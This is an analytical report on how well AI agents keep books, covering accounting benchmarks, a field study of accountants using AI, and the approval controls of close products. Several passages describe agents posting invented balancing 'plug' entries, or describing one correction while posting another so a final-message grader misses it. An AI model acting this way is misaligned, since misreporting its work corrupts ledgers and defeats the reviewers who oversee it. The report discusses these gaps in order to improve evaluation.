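The smaller task set alone could account for the increase. Suppose the 100 tasks all come from the original 160. Opus 5.5's score would then rise from 61.8% to 71.5% without any improvement in the model if it had averaged 45.6% on the 60 tasks that Mercor dropped. Such an average would be plausible because the tasks vary a lot in difficulty. The new rule on hedging, however, could lower scores. To measure progress between the rounds, Mercor would need to publish an older model's score on the 100 tasks.

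Mercor has not changed its conclusion that the best models now meet most of the criteria but fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

### How accountants do on similar tasks

Kern and colleagues write that the best models complete just over half of the work a professional would. This assumes that a professional would score close to 100%. A quality check provides some evidence for that assumption. Experts who had not seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers differed from the answer key on only 3 of 276 criteria, all in one task.

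Less experienced accountants did far worse in a later experiment. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience to complete simplified versions of four tasks. They averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Barton puts the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Opus 5 and $10.35 for the accountants.

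The gap between the two groups of people is surprisingly large, especially since the second group had easier tasks. The experts may have had more time or more relevant experience. Small oversights also lower scores sharply, because one missed figure can make several later answers wrong. Barton says the task authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

The accountants were also working at an unfamiliar company with no colleagues to ask. At their own firms they would know many of the suppliers and could call somebody about a strange invoice. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent can beat an accountant at searching unfamiliar files for well-defined answers, but much weaker evidence of who would do a better close.

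It is also a poor guide to the harder tasks. Opus 5 scored 100% on the simplified versions, but in September it scored 54.5% on the full benchmark. OpenAI's o3 also scored above the accountants' average on the simplified tasks, but the agent running on it in AccountingBench gave up within a month.

### What the grader doesn't check

APEX-Accounting can't measure compounding errors, because every task starts from the experts' version of the books. An agent that records a $12,000 insurance payment as an expense in one task will not find prepaid insurance $12,000 too low in the next. Mercor could test this by giving an agent a company's 16 tasks in sequence and keeping its changes to the ledger after each one. Comparing those scores with the scores from separate tasks would show how much the agent's earlier mistakes lower its scores on later tasks.

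The grading can also miss false entries because the judge reads only the final message. An agent could describe the right correction but post a different one, or leave a $100 balancing entry in miscellaneous expense without mentioning it, and neither would lower its score. Comparing the ledger before and after each task would help catch such entries, particularly in the data entry tasks. Rana and Ivanov do a similar check for changes to unrelated records.

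These agents have less reason to plug a difference than Penrose's did, however. They don't have to make two balances agree before they can continue, and the criteria often require the specific transaction or amount behind a discrepancy, so an invented explanation would usually fail. If agents post few plugs in this test, the test's design may be the reason.

Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for more information, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to reply. Each remaining task is supposed to have one defensible answer in the files. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent facing an unexplained $100 would leave it in a suspense account and ask the bookkeeper about it.

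## Tests made of separate bookkeeping tasks

Other benchmarks divide bookkeeping into smaller tasks than APEX-Accounting does, sometimes down to a single journal entry. Short tasks are easier to grade, and current models do well on them. But a month-end close contains dozens of such tasks, and the bookkeeper isn't given the facts for each one.

### Writing ledger entries in 2025

*Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* (Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues, January 2025) tested five small models on Beancount, a bookkeeping program that keeps its ledger in a plain text file. Each model received the balance sheet of a large company, such as Airbus or SAP. The model had to invent a business event that would change a liquidity ratio, such as short-term assets divided by short-term debts, and then write the ledger entry for it.

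Beancount rejects an entry that doesn't balance or that names an unknown account. Of the 300 answers that an expert examined, 120 had no entry, 53 used an unknown account and 70 didn't balance. The program accepted the other 57, or 19%, but only 25 of those, fewer than half, were correct. Both the event and the entry were right in only seven answers.

The grading may have been slightly harsh. Figueroa and colleagues call one entry nonsensical because the model "sold" long-term debts for €700, increasing both cash and debt. But a company that issues a bond is selling its own debt, and this is the correct entry for that. The models were also small even for their time, and the two designed for programming produced no entries because they kept answering that they were waiting for more input.

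The study is now mainly of historical interest because Claude Opus 5 got everything right on Barton's four simplified tasks. Earlier scores had risen from near zero for GPT-4o to about 69% for GPT-5.

### Finch: spreadsheets from real companies

Real company files are messier than tasks written for a test. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws its 172 workflows mostly from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and from the files of other financial institutions and governments. Each workflow is a job with one or more connected tasks, such as importing data, correcting a calculation and producing a report.

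People graded the results, and an agent passed only if it did what the instructions asked without critical errors, omissions or unintended changes. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 66 workflows, or 38.4%, and took an average of 16.8 minutes on each. In an earlier version of the paper, *FINCH* (2025), the model passed 48.6% of the workflows with one task, 33.3% of those with three, and one of the 18 with four or five.

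One bookkeeping case is an equity roll-forward test, which checks that the owners' stake at the start of a period, plus profit and new investment and minus dividends, equals the stake at the end. If the stake starts at $400,000, profit is $60,000 and dividends are $20,000, it should end at $440,000. The arithmetic is simple, but the agent has to collect the figures from different sheets. Finch's workbooks average eight sheets and often use similar names for different amounts, so an agent could easily use profit before tax instead of profit after tax.

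Some agents also replaced formulas with fixed numbers, an error that the human graders sometimes missed. This would matter in monthly bookkeeping, because totals that were right in March would not update when somebody entered April's figures.

Finch's pass rate measures more than bookkeeping. Only ten workflows concern receivables or payables, and many others involve trading, budgeting or forecasting. The models tested date from 2025, so the 38.4% is better evidence of how difficult real files are than of what agents can do now.

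### DualEntry's 101 tasks

DualEntry, a company that sells accounting software with built-in AI, runs *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*. Its 101 synthetic tasks cover eight areas and resemble a bookkeeper's daily jobs.

| Area | Tasks | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction classification | 13 | Chooses an account for a bank transaction |
| Journal entries | 13 | Writes balanced entries with the right accounts and amounts |
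| Accounts payable | 13 | Records bills, supplier payments and credits |
| Accounts receivable | 12 | Records invoices, customer payments and credits |
| Bank reconciliation | 12 | Finds reconciling items and calculates adjusted balances |
| Financial reporting | 13 | Works out ratios, cash flow and balance sheet figures |
| Month-end close | 12 | Handles accruals, deferrals, depreciation and reversals |
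| Accounting knowledge | 13 | Answers multiple-choice questions |

The model gets a list of accounts and the few facts it needs. When a task calls for a record, such as a bill or a journal entry, the model drafts it with a tool, and a program compares the draft with a fixed answer. In the October 2026 version, a run passes if it scores at least 0.8, and the model must pass two of three runs to get credit for the task.

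Grading against fixed answers takes little compute, is repeatable, and avoids the judgment calls of a language model acting as judge. But a pass mark below 1 could let a serious error through. If the program gave equal weight to five fields of a bill, for example, a draft with only the amount wrong would still score 0.8.

A draft is also easier to grade than a change to a working ledger. The model works in an isolated environment with no live books, so the grading program doesn't have to check for duplicate entries or changes to old transactions, though these are among the errors a company would most want to know about.

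### Scores from March to October

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the benchmark's first round with 66.0%, according to *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (Chun, 2026). DualEntry then added GPT-5.4. *AI Accounting Benchmark* (Chun, 2026) reports that in the March results GPT-5.4 scored 77.3%, the highest of 19 models, and GPT-4 scored 19.8%.

The averages hid large differences between kinds of work. Ignacio Brasca, the engineer who built the benchmark, said in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* that a model could score 92% on classification and only 30–40% on journal entries. Classification requires choosing one account, whereas a journal entry requires getting several accounts and amounts right. In bank reconciliation, models that were good at arithmetic often scored above 90%, while others left out deposits in transit and failed.

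Claude Opus 4.7 took the lead in April with 79.2%. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (Nestares, 2026) reports that it scored 92% on both classification and journal entries, 62% on financial reporting and 50% on month-end close. Nestares says every model did well on structured tasks and poorly on complex ones. By April, the best model had largely overcome the trouble with journal entries but still did poorly on the accruals and adjustments of a close.

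In the October version, the best overall score was 91.1%, and the best score on the close tasks was 91.7%, by Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). There are 12 close tasks, so the improvement over six months was from six right answers in April to 11 in October. With so few tasks, 11 out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 99%.

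Picking the highest score from a long list of models also inflates the figure. If ten models each had an 80% chance of passing any given close task, the chance that at least one of them passed 11 or 12 would be 96%. The October result is still good evidence that models can now do short close tasks, but weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better at them than the other models.

The overall leader passed 92 of the 101 tasks, 87 of them in all three runs. That is much more consistent than any model in APEX-Accounting's July results, probably because a short question with one fixed answer gives an agent fewer chances to make a mistake than a search through several files.

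### Why the rounds can't be compared

DualEntry warns against mixing results from different versions of its benchmark, which can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% in March and 80.2% in August, the latter according to Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. The number of tasks and the eight areas stayed the same, so the tasks themselves, the tools or the grading most likely changed. The March score was suspicious anyway, because it was far below the 61.4% scored by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. A fault in the way the harness ran Opus 4.6 could explain the low score.

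The grading rule has changed. In March, DualEntry said it marked each answer correct or incorrect, with no partial credit, so a draft that passes with a score of 0.8 in October might have failed then. Some of the rise from 77.3% to 91.1% must come from better models, given how much models have improved on other tests, but the published scores don't show how much. DualEntry could find out by running GPT-5.4 on the October version.

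The ranking of models in a single round may also be unreliable. In August, Grok 4.5 came first of 42 models with 84.2%, one task ahead of GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 5 by eight points. A company choosing between models would learn more by trying a few on its own past transactions.

DualEntry has a commercial interest in these results. Its posts argue that general-purpose models need validation and controls, which its software provides, so low scores support its argument. DualEntry calls the benchmark independent, although it wrote the tasks and runs the tests itself. The scores could still be accurate, and the high October scores support its argument less than the March scores did.

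### Facts that the task supplies

In Brasca's example of a classification task, an invented marketing company paid $450 to Staples, the office supply chain, on March 15, 2025, and the model has to name the account. The benchmark gives full marks for something like office supplies. That's a reasonable guess, but Staples also sells desks and computers, so a bookkeeper would need the receipt to know whether the $450 paid for paper, equipment that the company should depreciate, or something an employee bought for home.

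Short close tasks simplify the work in a similar way. A model asked to calculate an accrual might read in the question that a lawyer did $8,000 of work in March and has not sent a bill. In a real close, the hard part is discovering that the lawyer did the work. The ledger has no record of it, and the only evidence may be one email to a manager. An agent that answers every such question correctly could still leave the $8,000 out of March's books.

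A test on real transactions had the same gap. *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes how the model entered a quarter's 59 transactions for Kurkiewicz's own company, a UK software vendor. The model took 68 minutes and used $2.73 of tokens. The company's net VAT (value-added tax) came out within seven pence of the figure people had prepared.

Those people had also searched mailboxes for invoices, requested missing ones from suppliers and worked out circumstances that no document explained. The model received the receipts and notes explaining those circumstances. Kurkiewicz puts the model's cost at under 1% of a bookkeeper's fee, but the fee also pays for this extra work. A small VAT difference also doesn't rule out misclassified expenses, because two accounts can have the same VAT treatment.

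*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on bundles of documents. The easiest bundles have about 8 to 12 documents and the hardest about 25 to 35, including some that look relevant but aren't. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce the closing balance sheet. If the documents contradict each other, it should report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

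The best of six models, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, got the balance sheet exactly right for 46.5% of the bundles without contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash got 95% right at the easiest level and 2% at the hardest. Some of the failures were errors in adding up the entries. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right 6.7% of the time, but when Tumpati and colleagues ran its entries through a ledger program, 47.3% came out right. Companies would use accounting software to do the adding, so the rate with the ledger program is the fairer measure of what a model could do in practice.

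Citation errors are harder to fix with software. On a smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions to cite correctly lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. The errors seem to come from difficulty selecting evidence rather than from missing the requirement to cite it. A harness that checked every entry against its cited documents would have sent back about half of this model's otherwise correct entries.

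The documents in these bundles are still clean text and contain everything the model needs. Newer models would probably score higher. But even the best models fully solve few of Benchek and colleagues' multi-file tasks, so finding and connecting the facts remains much harder than recording them.

### From task accuracy to a whole close

Suppose a month-end close consists of 50 tasks and an agent has a 91.1% chance of getting each one right. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

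0.911⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0095, or about 1%.

The agent would make 4.5 mistakes on average. To have a 90% chance of a close with no mistakes, it would need to get 99.8% of the tasks right.

The calculation assumes that the company's tasks are about as hard as DualEntry's. Many of the company's tasks are easier, such as recording the same rent every month. If the agent therefore got 99% of its tasks right, the chance of a perfect month would be 61%. But the agent would also have to find facts that the benchmark supplies, which would lower its accuracy.

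It is also doubtful that tasks in the same workflow succeed or fail independently. In Finch, GPT 5.1 Pro passed 48.6% of single-task workflows. If tasks were independent and equally hard, it should have passed about 11% of three-task workflows, but it passed 33%. Either the tasks in longer workflows were easier, or the model was more likely to pass a task when it passed the others in the same workflow.

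The 1% would mean something different if failures clustered in certain kinds of task. An agent that always mishandles leases but gets everything else right would close the books perfectly at a company with no leases, and never at a company that has them. Such failures would be easier to manage than random mistakes, because the company could give the leases to a person.

Perfection is also a strict standard. A $450 purchase in the wrong expense account rarely affects a decision, while a missing $50,000 bill might. Benchmarks that count tasks give both errors the same weight. An owner would want to know how large the mistakes are and whether they stay in the books, since those that do can cause trouble in later months, as in AccountingBench.

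Review has a large effect on the result. The table still assumes 50 independent tasks at 91.1% accuracy, but adds a reviewer who checks every task, corrects some share of the mistakes and adds no new ones.

| Share of mistakes corrected | Mistakes left, on average | Chance that all 50 tasks are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

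In a guest post for CFO.com, Chun argues that a company can manage a 20% error rate if it validates and reviews the AI's output before recording it in its books. At that rate, the agent would get ten of the 50 tasks wrong, and a reviewer who corrected 90% of the mistakes would still leave one in an average month. This may be acceptable if the mistake is small. But to catch that many, the reviewer has to check every task closely, which for some entries means opening the invoice and redoing the work.

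An automatic check on totals is a poor substitute for that reviewer. Tumpati and colleagues tested a program that added up a model's entries and showed the model where its balance sheet differed from them. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But on 23 bundles with contradictory documents, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the contradiction fell by 52 points. The feedback gave the model differences to remove, when the model should have reported that the documents didn't agree.

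## A field study of accountants who close the books with AI

Most of the benchmarks so far test agents whose work nobody corrects. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants who use AI software but remain responsible for the books. The accountants who used AI closed the month 7.5 days sooner, kept more detailed ledgers and worked for more clients each week. This is good evidence that accountants find the software useful, but the main measures of quality don't distinguish correct entries from plausible wrong ones.

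The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in 2026. The surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, so the software is older than most of the models in the 2026 benchmarks. The software also did less than an agent that runs a close. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, it classified transactions, summarized contracts, detected anomalies, and attached confidence scores to its recommendations, which the accountant could accept or change.

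### The survey and the company records

The researchers surveyed 277 accountants. Each described three consecutive workweeks, including clients, billable hours, time spent on different tasks and use of AI, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. About 10%, or roughly 28 people, used AI in their daily routines, and another 10% had never tried it.

Nine of the 277 accountants worked for a firm that had partnered with the researchers, and nearly all the others used that firm's software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. They were probably more open to new software than accountants in general. Zhang, who worked on a different study of AI adoption, told Accounting Today that researchers use different samples of accountants and that none of the samples is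 unbiased.

The company records cover more than 200,000 transactions at 79 small and medium-sized businesses on one AI accounting platform.

| Difference for accountants using AI | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients a week | Survey | Clients worked for in each week |
| 21% more billable hours | Survey | Hours charged to clients |
| 8.5 percentage points less time on data entry | Survey | Share of the working week, for extensive users of AI |
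| 7.5 days off the close | Company records | Days from month-end to the close |
| 12% more detail in the ledger | Company records | Number of different accounts used |

The precision of the estimated difference in closing times depends more on the number of companies than on the number of transactions, because a company closes only once a month and one that is slow in March is probably slow in April. As an illustration, if 40 of the 79 companies used AI and companies' typical closing times had a standard deviation of ten days, the margin of error around the 7.5-day difference would be about 4.4 days. The true difference could then be anywhere from three to twelve days.

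### How large the gains are

Accountants who used AI supported about 55% more clients a week, but CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that they did not have significantly more unique clients. For example, if two accountants have 20 clients each, one might work on the books of ten in a typical week, while the other uses AI and gets to 15 or 16. This doesn't mean that a firm could give each accountant 55% more clients. Working on each set of books more often could still help, because problems are easier to sort out while people remember the transactions.

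AI users also reported more billable hours, so they may have served more clients partly by working more. Dividing the ratio for clients (1.55) by the ratio for billable hours (1.21) gives about 28% more clients per billable hour, but this is a rough figure because it combines two averages.

The working paper reports that accountants who used AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their week on routine work, which is 3.4 hours of a 40-hour week. They spent more time on client communication and quality assurance. Some summaries say AI users spent 8.5% less time on routine work, which understates the result. If data entry takes ten hours a week, 8.5% less is 51 minutes.

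The 7.5-day reduction is from a slow starting point. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports that the close takes 21.6 days on average and 14.1 days with AI, a reduction of 35%. If these are calendar days, a company that already closes within ten business days is about as fast as the AI users in the study, so it shouldn't expect to save another week.

Closing sooner also leaves more to estimate. Suppose a lawyer sends a bill on April 18 for $8,000 of work done in March. An accountant who closes March on April 21 can record the actual bill, but one who closes on April 14 has to accrue an estimated cost and may overlook it. To tell whether the faster closes were as good as the slower ones, the researchers would need to know how often accountants missed costs like this.

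### Detail and accuracy

The researchers measured a ledger's detail by counting the different accounts its transactions used. A company with 50 accounts in use would have 56 after a 12% increase. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of a broad payroll category split into bonuses, benefits and meals. An owner can learn more from those figures than from one total if the entries are right.

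The number of accounts in use doesn't measure whether the entries are correct. If the software records a hosting bill as a software subscription, and the company already uses both accounts, the number doesn't change. If it creates an unnecessary account for the bill, the ledger counts as more detailed. Recording the phone bill under telephone one month and office costs the next could also raise the count. A made-up entry in miscellaneous expense that forces the books to balance, or an invented payment for office supplies, would not lower it.

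Other writers have made stronger claims about quality than these measures support. Benchek and colleagues cite the study as a survey that found AI improved the quality of accountants' work, and Public Accountant writes that quality did not fall and in many cases improved. The researchers were more cautious, writing in a passage quoted by CFO Brew that consistently better reporting also depends on "proactive error management, high-quality input data, and careful human supervision."

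Their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), lists outcomes that would be more sensitive to wrong entries, including the quality of accruals and how well the accounts predict future cash flow. Researchers can judge accrual quality by comparing estimates with later payments. An $8,000 accrual for a bill that never arrives would lower measured accrual quality but not change the number of accounts.

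Independent accountants could test this more directly by checking a random sample of entries against the invoices, without knowing which entries involved AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, they would need to check about 3,800 entries with AI and 3,800 without. That is less than 4% of the transactions in the study. They would need a larger sample if errors cluster within companies.

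The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment added to the study, in which the researchers randomly gave some participants AI help with categorizing transactions. Those participants were faster and more accurate on average, but following the AI when its recommendation departed from the consensus could increase the risk of error. AI may also help less elsewhere in the close, because DualEntry's results show that choosing an account is one of the tasks models do best.

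### When accountants overrode the software

More experienced accountants used AI more for simple work and less for difficult work. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. These differences are modest but consistent with the benchmark results for both kinds of task.

Experienced accountants were also more likely to step in when the software reported low confidence, and they gained more from using it. Less experienced accountants sometimes relied on the software despite a low confidence score and sometimes underused its suggestions, according to the researchers, quoted in CFO Dive. Even so, accountants in general tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction, according to MIT Sloan.

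Confidence scores can help accountants find errors with less checking. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 transactions in a month. It gives 900 of them high confidence scores and gets 98% of those right, and it gives the other 100 low scores and gets 70% right. That makes 18 errors in the high-confidence group and 30 in the low-confidence group. An accountant who checks only the low-confidence group and corrects 90% of its errors removes 27 of the 48 errors by checking a tenth of the transactions.

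Of the 21 remaining errors, 18 are among the confident answers, which nobody has checked. Checking a random 50 of those 900 transactions would find one error on average, with about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Over several months of such checks, the accountant would learn whether to trust high-confidence answers, though most of the errors would stay in the ledger.

The scores work as a filter only if they are reasonably accurate. The accountants' behaviour shows that they used the scores, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than comparing the scores with correct answers. A company can make that comparison with its own corrections. If it checks 100 recommendations that the software rated 90% likely to be right, about ten should be wrong if the scores are accurate.

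In the survey, 62% of the accountants said they worried about errors from AI, while nearly half said AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy.

### Whether AI caused the faster closes

The companies were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a well-run company may both adopt new software early and close its books quickly. The study could therefore have found a difference this large even if AI had no effect.

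For example, suppose half of the companies are well organized and close in 12 days, while the others take 24. If 80% of the organized companies use AI but only 20% of the others do, the AI users will close in 14.4 days on average and the non-users in 21.6, a difference of 7.2 days even though the software saves no time.

Other differences between companies could have similar effects. A company that receives nearly all its invoices electronically will find AI easier to use and will also wait less for paperwork. Growth may lead a company both to need more accounts and to buy AI software. Statistical controls can adjust for differences that researchers measure, such as size, but the organization of a finance team is hard to measure. In the survey, accountants who like AI may also give more generous estimates of how much they get done.

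The time saved on data entry also seems too small to explain the faster closes on its own. At 3.4 hours a week, it comes to about 15 hours a month, so even if an accountant saved all of it after month-end, the last client's close would come less than two working days sooner. The rest of the 7.5 days would have to come from something else, such as AI helping accountants keep up with the books during the month, quicker answers from clients, or differences between companies that existed before they used AI.

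In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie (2024) planned in November 2024 to answer their questions with a randomized controlled trial. By April 2025, the registration described an evaluation based on the partner's field data, plus an experiment with about 300 recruited accountants that would address part of the self-selection problem. Under the plan, 50 would be assigned to use AI and 50 to work without it, while another 200 would answer surveys.

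That experiment supports a causal claim about categorizing transactions. AI therefore probably contributed to the faster closes, but the experiment can't show how many of the 7.5 days were due to AI. To find out, the researchers could introduce the software at different companies in randomly chosen months and compare each company's closing times before and after. They would also need to check the entries, since a company can close sooner by reviewing less.

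### Why supervised books can hold up

These results are compatible with AccountingBench, in which Penrose's agents worked without accountants' help and their balances were more than 15% off by the end of the year. The accountants in the field study could correct each month's books before the next month began, which gave the software better opening balances and better examples to follow. They also did more of the difficult work themselves.

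Penrose compared balances with a CPA's, while the field study's main measures of the books were the closing date and the number of accounts. A ledger with balances 15% off could still close in two weeks and use 56 accounts. It's unlikely that many of the reviewed ledgers were that wrong, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Supervision helps only if the accountant checks the work. Murray reports that junior staff were more likely to accept AI output at face value, even when the software had marked it as uncertain, and that the study found early evidence of possible AI errors getting past human reviewers. If an accountant approves every suggestion without checking it, the books are effectively unsupervised, even though the records show a person signed off each month.

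*AI Framing and Review Behavior* uses a design that could measure this. Researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute registered the experiment for January 2026. HR and finance professionals review documents with planted errors after being told that the assistant is an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The researchers measure how many errors the reviewers find, when they refer a problem to someone else, and how confident they are in signing off. An accounting firm could do something similar by planting ten wrong entries in a practice ledger and counting how many its staff correct before they close the month.

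## Products that close the books and what they let the agent post

On December 27, 2024, Bench, a Vancouver company that kept books for small American businesses, closed without warning. The Information reported that the owner of a small publishing company learned of the closure by email that morning and couldn't reach her loan statements or tax returns on Bench's website. Bench used both software and staff bookkeepers. Several companies now sell AI agents meant to do much of the same work with fewer people.

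### What failed at Bench

Bench's customers paid a subscription for software and in-house bookkeepers. *The Limits of Founder Friendly* (Newcomer, 2025) reports roughly 10,000 customers and $35 million of annualized revenue in 2021, or $3,500 a year per customer. If a bookkeeper cost Bench $70,000 a year, including benefits, the fees from 20 customers would cover the bookkeeper and leave nothing for engineers, sales staff or interest. Bench therefore needed each bookkeeper to handle many more customers, and their finances were often a mess.

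Better software was one way to do that. But Bench was putting about two-thirds of its engineering resources into exploratory projects outside its core bookkeeping service. Some executives and board members doubted the largest project, a banking business.

Bench's bankruptcy filings show that its service was expensive to run. According to TechCrunch's *Bench burned through $135 million before shutting down*, the company lost almost $30 million on $42 million of revenue in the year to March 2023, and about half that the next year on $49 million. It therefore spent about $1.70 per dollar of revenue in the first of those years and $1.30 in the second. By the end it had less than $1.2 million in cash and owed its main lender $51 million. If it was still losing money at the second year's rate, the cash would have lasted about a month.

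The filings don't give the exact reason for the shutdown. BetaKit's *Bench had a crazier holiday break than your startup* (2025) cites a report that a bank called in the company's debt. It also quotes an anonymous source who found that providing human bookkeeping while building a scalable platform was harder than expected, so too little automation may have contributed. But former leaders and investors also blame the debt, the pressure for growth and the replacement of the founder. It is still unclear how much each factor mattered. The losses don't show whether the books were accurate.

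When Bench announced its closure, customers learned how much they depended on one supplier. Bench promised them ten weeks to download their data, and three days later Employer.com, a payroll and onboarding company, agreed to buy it. *Cloud accounting software* (2025), from the English accountancy body ICAEW, suggests that accountants either back up their clients' data or tell clients how to do it. Dependence on a supplier still matters in choosing an AI product, because some vendors supply the ledger while others sell agents that work in a ledger the customer keeps elsewhere. If a vendor that sells only the agent closes, the customer keeps the books.

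### What the agent may post

An agent's draft entry doesn't change the ledger until somebody approves it, but if the agent can post entries itself, the ledger changes immediately and somebody has to find any mistakes afterwards.

Agentic Close, which went on sale in June 2026, uses AI models to post transactions as they arrive from bank feeds, bills, invoices and statements, according to its maker, Digits (2026). If a model isn't confident about an item, the software puts it on a checklist for the accountant. Digits trained these models specifically for bookkeeping and contrasts them with general-purpose language models, so the benchmark scores of Claude or GPT models may be a poor guide to how well Digits' models work.

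Accruals and prepaid costs follow a stricter rule. The software drafts a schedule and shows its assumptions, and the accountant must approve it. The software then makes the monthly entries automatically, so one approval can cover a year of them. Suppose a $12,000 insurance policy runs for two years, but the draft spreads the cost over one and the accountant doesn't notice. The software will record $1,000 of expense each month instead of $500. After a year, the books will show no prepaid insurance, although $6,000 of coverage remains. Every entry will match the approved schedule, so only a comparison with the policy would reveal the mistake.

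Puzzle (2026) released AI Close to accountants in July. The accountant describes the firm's process in plain English and agents draft the work, but nothing posts to the ledger without an accountant's approval. Kinter (2026) sells agents that handle only expenses, working on top of NetSuite and QuickBooks. They prepare accruals, identify prepaid costs and draft journal entries for review. Kinter calls the agents autonomous, but by this description they propose journal entries rather than post them. Kinter also lists "automate payroll entries" among their tasks but doesn't make clear whether those entries need approval.

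As of February 2026, the QuickBooks accounting agent posted transactions automatically in only a few cases, according to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*. These included matching bank transactions to paychecks from QuickBooks Payroll or to bills paid through QuickBooks Bill Pay. This limit is sensible because Intuit's software handled those payments and already has a record of what they were for. The agent groups other transactions it is very confident about, and the user can post the whole group with one click.

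Intuit has also told accountants that the agent "will never post anything without your knowledge". That is a weaker promise than Puzzle's, because a user can know about an entry without having approved it.

Some products let the customer decide what the agent may post. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* describes a closing assistant that can calculate and post accruals, with users controlling how far its agents go in posting to the journal. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes a template for a month-end closer that runs the checklist and prepares journal entries. Ledge, a competitor, quotes Anthropic's advice that firms adapt the templates to their own approval flows, and argues that this leaves the customer to build and maintain the controls. Ledge has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair, because two companies could use the same template and give the agent very different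 powers.

| Product | What the agent works from | What it can post | What people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits Agentic Close | Bank feeds, statements, bills and invoices | Transactions as they arrive, and monthly entries from approved schedules | Exceptions and new schedules |
| Puzzle AI Close | Puzzle's ledger and the firm's description of its process | Nothing without approval | Every entry |
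| Kinter | Expense records in NetSuite or QuickBooks | Unclear for payroll; other journal entries are drafts | Drafted journal entries |
| Intuit Accounting Agent, February 2026 | Bank transactions, payroll and bill payments | Matches to payments that QuickBooks handled | Other transactions, singly or in a group |
| SAP closing assistant | Receivables, payables, assets and ledger accounts | Accruals and other entries, within the user's settings | Depends on the settings |
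| Anthropic month-end closer | Data sources the firm connects | Depends on how the firm sets it up | Depends on how the firm sets it up |

Pamarco, which makes parts for printing and packaging machinery, uses agents to run whole tasks in the close. PYMNTS, citing a Microsoft case study, reports that the agents check the list of outstanding tasks every hour, run any whose earlier steps are complete, and email the results. Employees handle exceptions and approvals. Without the hourly check, a task can wait hours for somebody to notice that it is ready. But if a step such as depreciation finishes with the wrong amount and raises no exception, the next task could begin within the hour and use that amount.

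### Checks written in plain English

Digits lets an accounting firm write instructions, such as to flag large expenses or transactions with no supplier, and converts them into fixed checks. A fixed check gives the same result every time it sees the same entry, whereas a language model that reviews a ledger twice may flag different entries. Fixed checks also use so little computing power that they can run on every transaction. Digits says they run "without hallucinating", which is a reasonable description of the finished checks, but Digits can still convert an instruction incorrectly, and the instruction itself can be wrong.

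Suppose a firm asks the software to flag equipment purchases over $2,500. A check that looks only in the equipment account will miss a $4,000 machine that the model booked as repairs, because the check relies on the same classification it is supposed to test. It will also miss a $4,000 machine paid for in two $2,000 installments if it tests each payment separately. Before relying on a new check, the firm could run it on an old month with known mistakes and count how many it finds.

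Agentic Close automatically resolves the clear-cut problems it finds and sends those requiring judgment to the accountant with a recommended action. Because the software can change the books as well as review them, its changes need to be recorded in the same way as the original entries. Intuit makes a more modest claim for its agent, which reviews financial reports for problems such as duplicates and income that should have been deferred. It says this review supplements the accountant's own and doesn't cover every account.

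None of these checks replaces tracing each entry to a document the agent can't change. For example, a rule that flags entries with no supplier will pass an invented payment that names one.

### Reversing a wrong entry

Accountants usually correct a posted entry with a second one that swaps the debit and the credit. Both stay in the ledger, so a reviewer can see the mistake and the correction. The launch announcements for Agentic Close, AI Close and Kinter don't explain how a user reverses an agent's work. An accountant can presumably reverse a single entry by hand in any of them, but correcting the ledger would be harder if an agent had applied a wrong rule to 300 transactions over four months.

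To fix that, the accountant has to find all 300, leave similar but correct entries alone, and check whether later entries depend on the wrong ones. A label on each entry showing which rule or model produced it would make this much easier. QuickBooks puts an AUTO or RULE badge on every transaction it posts automatically, which at least gives the accountant a list to start from. Intuit describes these badges only for automatic posting, so a transaction a user accepted in a group may not have one.

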